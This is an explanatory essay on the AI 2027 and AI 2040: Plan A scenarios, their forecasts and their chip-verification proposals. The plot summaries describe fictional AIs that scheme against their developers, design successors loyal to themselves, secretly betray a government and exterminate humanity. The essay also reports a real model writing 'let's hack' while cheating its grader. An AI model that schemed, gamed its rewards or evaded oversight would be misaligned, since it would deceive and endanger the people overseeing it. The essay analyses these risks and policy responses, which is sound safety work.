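# AI 2040: Plan A, the successor to AI 2027, and why its authors call it the least bad plan

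## The two scenarios and the ideas they share

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* are detailed, year-by-year scenarios of how artificial intelligence might surpass people at almost every mental task and what would then happen to them. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, produced both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a race between the United States and China that ends in human extinction or, with a fair amount of luck, in prosperity under the control of very few people. *AI 2040*, which followed fifteen months later, is a recommendation. It describes what might happen if the American and Chinese governments agreed to delay the most powerful AI until 2040.

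### The project and its authors

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI and called for more openness from the leading AI companies when he left. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

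*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, founder of an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips; and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and volunteered to rewrite the group's material in a livelier style. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The document runs to about 40,000 words, including its notes and appendices. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

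Larsen led the work on *AI 2040*, which came out on 9 July 2026. He wrote it with Lifland, Dean, Kokotajlo and two newcomers, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario is 90 pages long, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, and more than a dozen supplements give further details. Alexander is a useful guide to the plan, but not an independent one. He is not a named author this time, but he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario includes some of his writing, though less than before, and that staying off the list left him freer to discuss the plan as he liked.

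### Terms and milestones

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Compute means the chips and datacenters that train and run AI. The authors often count it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intended. The problem arises because nobody writes those goals into a modern AI line by line. A company trains a large neural network on text and then on tasks, reinforcing the behaviour it likes, and afterwards it can only watch how the system behaves and guess at what is happening inside. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to psychology. They also distinguish two degrees of failure. An AI that flatters its users and covers up its mistakes, but has no plan against them, is misaligned but not adversarially so. An adversarially misaligned AI understands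 that its goals differ from its developers' and schemes to achieve its own.

An intelligence explosion, or takeoff, is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs once AI does most of the work of improving AI. The authors measure it with a "progress multiplier". If a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI, its multiplier is 1.5. They estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, so a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

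A high multiplier also doesn't mean that progress would continue forever. Suppose that human researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years of work. A company with a multiplier of 100 would run into the same limits in 18 to 37 days. The argument for an explosion therefore holds only if the limits lie well above human ability and AI can do the research needed to reach them.

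Kokotajlo and colleagues mark the climb with four milestones, dated here as they fall in the version of the story where nobody slows down.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 |
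| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

That is nine months from top to bottom. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the nine months would become nearly four years, which would give a government much more time to respond.

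The later work adds two terms. The automated coder is AI that can do the coding work of AI research. It is close to the superhuman coder in the table, and the authors now measure takeoff from it. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats top human experts in every field. It comes before superintelligence, and Plan A pauses at this level.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain focuses on AI agents that can speed up AI research, and succeeds in building them. China, with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, pools its researchers around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. A month later its successor, Agent-3, takes over the coding. By September, OpenBrain is running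 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and able to think at about 50 times human speed. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and most of the human staff can barely follow it.

Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. It intends to build the next model to serve its own goals rather than the ones OpenBrain wrote down. Researchers notice something is wrong, but all their evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*. The White House responds with an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and the story splits at the committee's decision on whether to keep using Agent-4.

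In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 is so useful that officials soon rely on it for nearly everything. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons. In 2029 they make peace on terms proposed by the AIs, which agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The deal is a real compromise between the two misaligned AIs, but it leaves humans out. In mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's expansion, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

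In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Several dozen outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and get it shut down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds a line of systems that reason in readable English, so that people can see bad intentions as they form. To protect the lead over China in the meantime, the President uses emergency powers to merge the five next-largest American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The race with China continues until the summer of 2028. An aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, only four months later than superintelligence arrives in the race ending. In July the two countries agree on a peace treaty and begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. Beijing doesn't know that DeepCent's misaligned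 AI has made a separate deal with Safer-4, betraying the Chinese government in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party. A world government forms under United Nations branding and obvious American control, and diseases and poverty disappear.

At that point the Oversight Committee holds power. It has grown to between ten and twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President, and must approve any change to the AI's goals. The committee has let the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly, but it did not have to. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this cannot last, since the public will eventually work out who controls the AIs and ask for that control back. The committee must then either give up its power or end democracy to keep it, and the authors find both outcomes plausible.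 In 2026, the AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as predicting extinction or "irreversible concentration of power", leaving out the possibility that the committee gives up its power.

### *AI 2040* and its five plans

*AI 2040* begins in much the same world. Without intervention, that world would reach superintelligence in 2030, as the AI Futures Project explained at the launch. Instead, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, put almost all AI chips where both can inspect them, and open AI research to the public so that dozens of companies can catch up. In the early 2030s the two governments raise the permitted level of AI together, and in the middle of the decade they pause at about the level of the best human minds. Huge numbers of AIs at that level then work on alignment, under guard, and transform the economy. Progress is slower than it would be without the agreement,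 but economic output still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Around 2040, once the alignment work has convinced everyone, governments give aligned AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

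The story also branches into four other courses that the United States might take. Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* gives each a one-line description, close to these:

- Plan A: agree with China on a verified slowdown, with superintelligence in 2040.
- Plan B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead this wins on safety.
- Plan C: have the leading lab spend part of its existing lead on safety.
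- Plan D: keep racing at full speed.
- Plan S: shut frontier development down indefinitely.

### The two dangers

AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A focus on the same two dangers. One is what the authors call misaligned takeover, in which AIs with goals their developers did not intend take control from humans. The other is concentration of power, in which a person or small group gains lasting control of a country or the world by controlling advanced AI.

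The case for expecting a takeover starts with training. Agent-4 spends most of its training learning to succeed at hard tasks and a small part learning to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders cannot tell honest answers from ones that merely look honest, so they reward both, and the AI ends up with whatever drives earned the best scores. Supervision then falls behind, because people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, and Agent-3 cannot keep up with Agent-4. By this stage the AIs do the research, so a misaligned one can design its own successor. It can take over without breaking out of its datacenter, by looking trustworthy until people have given it factories and weapons.

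AI 2027 could already cite some evidence for the start of this chain. OpenAI researchers had caught a model cheating its grading system during training, partly because it had written "let's hack" in its visible reasoning. That is good evidence that training can reward cheating, but much weaker evidence that cheating develops into a long-term plan against the developers. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the literature has no consensus on what goals an advanced AI would acquire, and they think it quite plausible that something like Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. A reader who doubts the takeover story will probably doubt it here, since the later steps follow fairly naturally once an AI has its own goals and is running the research.

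The race adds a reason not to stop. When the Oversight Committee meets, the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous, but everyone in the room can see that a pause would let DeepCent catch up. Under those conditions even well-meaning people can talk themselves into a compromise. The AI Futures Project generalises the point in *AI 2040*, which expects the winner of a race to have little lead and does not expect it to slow down on its own. The paper also says the industry has no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence beyond working it out along the way.

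Even if the technical work succeeds and AIs do what they are told, the people who control them could use them to seize power. Would-be dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AIs loyal to one person would remove that check. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a military coup by robot forces, and also a quieter route in which one faction gets superhuman political advice while its rivals get none, or get deliberately bad advice. If a company's rules require its AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to build a next generation that secretly serves him alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that this would not be illegal. The worry is older than their scenarios. In an email that surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told both men that the company's purpose included avoiding "an AGI dictatorship"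 (AGI is AI of roughly human generality).

A race also makes this danger worse. It gives governments a reason to keep the best systems secret and to merge rival projects, as the President does in the slowdown ending, and each such step leaves fewer people in charge. The AI Futures Project expects the winner's lead to be small, but fears what the winner could do with it because the explosion would be so fast. A few months is too little time to solve alignment carefully, but if AIs compress a year of research into each week, a few months alone with superintelligence could be enough to overpower everybody else. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and continue anyway, each perhaps believing he is a lesser evil than the others or than Xi Jinping.

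Solving alignment would not remove the second danger, a power grab. In one respect it creates that danger, because a would-be dictator can only use an AI that obeys. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think a power grab is inevitable. Developers who could align an AI to a person could also align it to the law, train it to refuse secret changes to its successors, and give many groups access to the same capabilities so that no faction gets far ahead. But some of the people who could order these safeguards would give up power by doing so.

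## From forecast to recommendation

*AI 2027* describes both dangers at length but offers no advice about them. In the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They invited readers to write competing scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. In *AI 2040*, much the same team addresses the same dangers and recommends what governments should do. Readers who treat it as a second forecast will misjudge much of it.

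### Three kinds of claim

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A conditional forecast is a claim about what would happen if something else happened first, and nobody can check it unless that condition is met. A recommendation is a claim about what someone ought to do, and it can be sound even when nobody is likely to follow it. For example, a doctor can be right to tell a patient to stop smoking even if the patient probably won't.

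AI 2027 is a forecast up to the committee's vote, and the race ending continues that forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story forward, one period at a time, without aiming at any particular outcome, then scrapped the whole draft and did it again. After finishing the race ending, they wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending is closer to a conditional forecast, since it depicts what might happen if the committee voted the other way.

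AI 2040 combines a recommendation with a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments implement Plan A but does not expect them to. Five of the six authors put the chance that it happens between 3% and 15%, according to Timewell. AI 2040 presents the plan's effects as a prediction of roughly how things would go if governments did implement it.

The division between forecast and recommendation is less clean when applied to particular events in the story. The American president's proposal of a deal in 2029 is pure recommendation. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that America has extra foresight in the story and makes only good choices. If no president ever makes the offer, the authors will have failed to persuade anyone, but they won't have made a wrong prediction.

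China's acceptance is harder to classify as a forecast or a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario credits the delay to decisive action by both governments, which makes acceptance look like advice to Beijing as well. But Alexander says the scenario assumes good behavior only from America, and that all other countries have to act believably, which includes trying to thwart America whenever they would benefit. If so, the authors are predicting that China would accept a serious offer. They argue that Chinese leaders have similar worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and that China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. In the story, Beijing also fears what the United States might do to it with superintelligence.

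If China turns down a serious offer, the first reading implies that nobody has implemented the plan and its predictions remain untested, while Alexander's implies that the authors made a mistake. His seems the better reading to judge them by. He reports that they spent more time justifying this step than most others, and it would be odd to work so hard on the plausibility of something they had only assumed.

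AI 2040 predicts that real output will grow by about 50% in 2032 if the deal is made, a number nobody can test in a world without the deal. The figures come from the authors' own economic model, and the authors are confident only in the broad picture of an economy transformed by AI and governments made very rich by it. The boom also depends on American policy after 2029. Washington has to set the limits on AI and robots, collect fees for permits, pay the money out to citizens, and honour the agreement through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander concedes that a reader may wonder where the political will comes from. The authors answer that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians see which policies work. The plan's recommendations therefore continue after the two governments sign, and its predictions assume that the country keeps choosing well for more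 than a decade.

### Why the authors changed genre

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi recalls one strong criticism of AI 2027, that it offered two stories and no practical path forward. In the story its authors expected, everybody dies. In the other, OpenBrain shuts down its best system at the last moment and things happen to turn out well. Thezvi compares this second story to a hail mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football, and thinks it showed only that survival was possible in theory.

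The authors were already planning to answer that complaint by October 2025, when the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announced that their next big project would be prescriptive. They have also given a moral reason for recommending a plan. The heads of the AI companies may each believe that they are the lesser evil. The authors agree that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but they did not want to advocate any strategy with so high a chance of extinction or dictatorship. They preferred to argue for something good and hope that others would join them. Kokotajlo told Axios that this was worth doing even for an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Alexander remembers him also making the more modest argument that Plan A can serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban datacenters or promises a job retraining programme, voters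 can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A.

AI 2040: Plan A presents its recommendations through a scenario because of a test its authors call scenario scrutiny. A policy paper could have made the same recommendations in far fewer pages, and a busy official would have found it easier to use.

### How scenario scrutiny works

The test starts with a policy proposal. The writer tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If someone in the story is passing up an obvious gain, the writer has to explain why or change the plot. For instance, two countries that agree to stop racing will probably keep looking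 for ways to break the agreement. The writer then asks what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if China had time to build its own supply of chips. Wherever the story fails, the writer revises the policy and tries again.

Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may not have decided who would build what, or under whose control. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy, such as retraining workers displaced by AI because governments retrained workers in earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI can do all office work, the displaced workers move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human being. The writer then has to say whether there are enough of those jobs and how long the automated researchers take to solve robotics. The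 retraining scheme turns out to prepare people for jobs that AI is about to take as well.

The demand to beat China is also inadequate. The authors quote the essayist Gwern, who asks what America would do after winning. Suppose America reaches human-level AI first, China responds with a crash programme, and America has a year before China catches up. America could use that year for sabotage, threaten air strikes, sell the technology to Beijing or simply enjoy the economic growth. The demand doesn't specify which of these to choose, and some of them lead to war.

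The authors' treatment of legal liability is more debatable. They put a strict liability law into the world of AI 2027, at the point where OpenBrain suspects Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. The law may have prevented a few risky products earlier, but it has no bearing on the choice OpenBrain faces. The authors admit that someone who worries mainly about people misusing AI would write a different story, one in which courts survive long enough to make companies pay for the harm they cause. They also accept that a modest measure doesn't have to solve the whole problem. These are large concessions, because whether a proposal passes the test depends on the future in which the writer places it, and a supporter of liability could presumably write a plausible future in which Plan A does no good. The test is useful for turning a vague dispute about policy into a more definite one about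 which future is likely, but it doesn't show which proposal is best.

The most convincing evidence for the method is a change the authors made to their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they wrote this out, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

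A plausible story is a minimum requirement. The authors compare it to the blueprint and cost estimate that a builder submits when bidding for a contract, which are necessary but not enough to justify hiring him. Plan A doesn't pass every part of the test. The most demanding part is the question about equilibrium, and Plan A doesn't apply it to the American government, which it assumes will act wisely. Some exemption of this kind is unavoidable, because advice has to leave open what its recipient will do, but this one covers eleven years of American politics. A commenter on the launch announcement pointed out one place where it matters. If voters come to fear the AI companies as much as the scenario supposes, a candidate's simplest promise is that the government will take them over. The commenter doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of the companies.

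The method does help people who doubt the premises. The writer Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom thezvi quotes, says he has no idea whether AI progress will be extremely rapid, whether alignment is very difficult or whether AI can replace most human labour. When he accepted those premises for the sake of argument, he was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions. The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He wants others to do so, especially for plans that might compete with his own. Until they do, any comparison will be between one detailed plan and several vague ones, and detail can count against a plan as well as for it because it gives critics more to attack.

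### What became of the two old endings

AI 2040 recasts the two possible endings of the AI 2027 forecast as courses of action, and advises against both. The appendix to its PDF edition describes the four alternatives to Plan A, and Timewell notes that Plan C is titled "The Slowdown" and Plan D "The Race". Thezvi describes Plan C as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness, and Plan D as the path the world is mostly still on.

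Moving from forecast to recommendation changes little for the race ending, which was already clearly bad because it ended in extinction. The slowdown ending is now judged less favorably. In 2025 it was the hopeful branch, and its one flaw was that a small committee controlled the AIs. A forecaster can describe such an outcome and leave readers to judge it. To recommend a course of action, the same forecasters had to judge it themselves, and they decided not to aim for a good result that depends on luck and the restraint of a few powerful men.

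AI 2040 also changes where the story splits, which in AI 2027 was over an AI that already existed and might already have been scheming. The split now comes in 2029, after an election dominated by AI, when a president chooses among five courses. Superintelligence would arrive the following year if nobody intervened. An elected government therefore makes the decision while there is still time to negotiate.

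### From 2027 to 2030 and back

If left alone, the world of AI 2027 fully automates AI research in 2027, and the world of AI 2040 does so in 2030. The three-year gap only partly reflects a change in the authors' expectations, because the two dates came from different people. When the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo thought there was roughly an even chance that things would go that fast or faster. Timewell explains that Larsen thought the same about 2030 when he started work on Plan A. The authors wanted their scenarios to cover different parts of the range they considered possible. Kokotajlo thinks events will probably go somewhat faster than AI 2040 depicts.

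The authors disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. By the time they finished AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought equally likely to prove too early or too late, had slipped to 2028. The other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario to clear up the confusion, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the mode comes before the median, so 2027 could be the most likely year even though their medians were later.

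In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the early part of their scenario against events. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace in February 2026 was about 0.65. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Most of the predictions that could not be measured, such as coding agents that work more like employees than like assistants, were on pace.

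This is a good result for a forecast with so many specific claims, though the authors scored it themselves and the total depends on how they average the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 0.75, which they consider a worse guide. A graph they published with AI 2027 also contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 0.66 of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 1.04 of the pace their model had implied. At the overall pace of 0.65, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which is close to the default in AI 2040.

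The estimated pace then began to rise, reaching about 0.75 in a preliminary analysis in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 0.7 and 0.9. The authors' expectations had moved much further over the same period. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced the models behind AI 2027 and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because it assumed a smaller boost from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) began to reverse this change, and in November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) more than reversed it.

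| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The last row understates the change because a superhuman AI researcher is more advanced than an automated coder. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

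The August dates in the table come from the authors' overall forecasts, which drew on three methods of predicting the automated coder: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives engineers, and revenue. The authors also published a simpler calculation based on the speed-up alone. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that a fully automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028, six months later than his overall forecast. The starting point is uncertain. The evaluation group METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, in a study it believed was biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Lifland's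 overall forecast had an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070.

Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, their model's probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. They now put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

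They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Several ways of extending the trends give dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. The similarity of these dates is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the most important inputs come from one company, but it is still strong evidence of acceleration in the process that the scenarios describe. The authors' record suggests taking their account of how AI would develop more seriously than any particular date. They expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, then overcorrected, and within a year had moved their medians by several years and back again. If the latest forecast is right, though, the explosion begins about two years before the agreement that is meant to control it.

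### Telling the aims from the realism

A story can also persuade people for bad reasons. The policy researcher Séb Krier has objected to AI 2040, arguing that a scenario makes a story look more coherent than it is. The AI Futures Project had already acknowledged the problem in its essay on scenario scrutiny. Writing a story out can make its author more confident without clearing up the confused parts, and people tend to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. But each uncertain step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The project's remedies are outside reviewers, footnotes marking which details matter, and several scenarios with different starting points, so that nobody fixates on one.

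When the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first read Plan A, he thought too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and not a fault in the plan. Thezvi adds that whatever actually happens will also include unlikely events. Both points are fair, but they don't resolve Krier's objection, because the unlikely events that occur may not be the ones a plan needs. Thezvi himself says that a good plan shouldn't rely on too many specific pieces of luck.

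Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticizes the genre of AI 2040. The project paid him to find fault with drafts of the scenario, then asked him to publish his remaining objections. In his essay "Selective Optimism", he describes AI 2040 as an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. The form is good for showing how the details of a decent future might fit together, but readers can't tell whether the authors included an event because they want it, don't mind it, or dislike it but think it realistic.

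His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040, two years after alignment becomes a science and one year after people begin to trust AIs. Ngo thinks this is far too abrupt for ordinary people to understand, let alone consent to. He can't tell whether the authors consider it the best possible outcome, the most realistic of the good ones or just the easiest to win support for. If they chose the pace because they thought nothing slower was politically feasible, he fears they have helped to make that true, since opponents can now point out that even people worried about AI want to move this fast. He had advised them to remove every date after the agreement because he thought the pace should depend on how the research goes and what voters decide.

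Larsen replied that a supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, separates the aspirational parts of the story from the realistic ones. The scenario sometimes marks the difference too. In the story, Americans receive $45,000 each from the proceeds of AI in 2032, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. Timewell notes that the authors call this "a concession to political reality" and not what they consider fair. A careful reader can therefore learn much of what is aspirational and what is realistic. But thezvi expects that most people who discuss the plan will never read it, and many who did read it told him they had the same trouble as Ngo.

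thezvi defends the dates, arguing that a story like this needs them and that critics would have mocked a version without any. He also says the authors would prefer a slower handover, which rather supports Ngo, because the scenario alone gives readers little reason to suspect this. Astral Codex Ten has an even better example. Alexander writes there that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", so the year in the title, the plan's best-known feature, is partly a storytelling convenience. He adds that if the AIs ask for time until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give it to them.

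Ngo applies the same complaint to the rivalry with China. He expects AI to cause so much trouble at home that both governments become cautious. In Washington, each party would fear what the other might do with AI, while Beijing prizes stability. A scenario that treats the race as given may encourage one. According to thezvi, Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk in these terms, so a plan addressed to them has to start there. This answer is about persuasion, and it doesn't settle whether the authors think the race is inevitable or have assumed it to get a hearing.

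Ngo also doubts that events will move as fast as the scenario describes. AI systems have improved at measured tasks much faster than they have changed the world, and he sees no good reason to assume that this gap will suddenly close. He expects the industry to gain power gradually, until in ten or twenty years control of AI matters about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does now. Kokotajlo rejected the charge that the team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his forecasting record and argued that using AI to speed up AI research is already an effect on the real world, and probably the most important one. The November estimate considerably strengthens his case because it concerns exactly that effect. It is weaker evidence for the next step in the argument, that very fast research inside a company would give it the power to overrule everyone outside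 it.

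## What Plan A asks governments to do

In the story, little restrains AI before 2029. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that does not change the race, and by the 2028 election the datacenters under construction cost twice the American military budget. From the 2029 deal onwards, the American and Chinese governments decide together how fast AI may advance. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, an interview recorded in August 2026, Kokotajlo said he may regret that the scenario has no serious domestic regulation before the deal. He thinks China would be more likely to accept rules that America had already begun to apply to itself.

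### The first year

The agreement begins with measures that are crude but easy to check. Both governments halt all new training runs, but companies can keep running their existing models. The owners of large datacenters and the chip factories that supply them publicly declare what they have bought and sold.

Plan A regulates chips because they are the hardest part of AI to hide. Software is easy to move across borders, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, housed in datacenters that are visible from space and need conspicuous power supplies. The chips come from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, and one Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

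The first declarations come from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the authorities account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute (about 2,800 H100-equivalents, or $18 million). These thresholds come from Timewell's summary of the website as it stood in late October. Each sale should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's declarations, so analysts from many countries can compare the lists and look for chips that left a factory but that no buyer declared. Each government also sends inspectors to the other's sites.

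About 1% of sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had taken the chips out of service. Analysts find half of this missing compute in datacenters identified from satellite images. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

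Many accounts of the plan instead cite 98.5%, which is the share of existing chips that Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten post, says the authors expect to be tracked down. That leaves 1.5% untraced. The scenario's 1% is the most that each government thinks the other could be hiding at the end of 2029. Both numbers are estimates of how a search would go. Even a small percentage would be a large number of chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute, the total is about 280 million, and 0.5% of that is 1.4 million.

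Chip smuggling offers some evidence of how well sales records work today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute in China. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, as it does in AI 2027, a third of that would be about 3% of the world total, three times what the scenario leaves untraced. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records, but Beijing would still have to declare any running in a large datacenter or risk having a satellite find them. The estimate suggests that purchase records alone would fall well short of tracing 99% of compute, and that the plan relies heavily on inspectors, images and informers to find the rest.

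### Checking what a datacenter is doing

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. In the story, each side fits the other's datacenters with devices that confirm nobody is training a new model. Researchers outside the project have been designing such devices. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that carries data into or out of a datacenter.

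The tap computes a hash of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct the data from it, but changing the data would change the hash. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors keep the hashes. Weeks later, an inspector can pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and the operator can't substitute more innocent data because its hash wouldn't match.

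The inspector still has to check that the record came from permitted work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes doing this in an air-gapped facility, which has no connection to the outside. A computer there repeats the calculation using the model that the operator declared. If the datacenter was answering customers' questions with an approved model, the same question should produce the same answer, but the results won't match if it was doing something else. The inspector learns whether they match without leaving with customers' conversations or a company's secrets.

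Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors must check. If 1% of a datacenter's records conceal forbidden work, an inspector who checks 500 at random has a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of missing all of it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that rough measures, such as the share of compute spent on training, would not be enough to catch covert development, so inspectors need this much detail. Taps on the outer wires can't detect work that stays inside the building, which is presumably why the system overview also allows for checks on the chips' memory.

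Most of this equipment is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for datacenters within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a datacenter that both sides trust to run the checks. Alexander estimates one to two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, so an agreement wouldn't have to rely on a single device. The cost seems manageable. The notes to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new datacenter would cost 0.1% to 1% more. The difficulty is timing, so the authors added a crash programme to the story before the deal.

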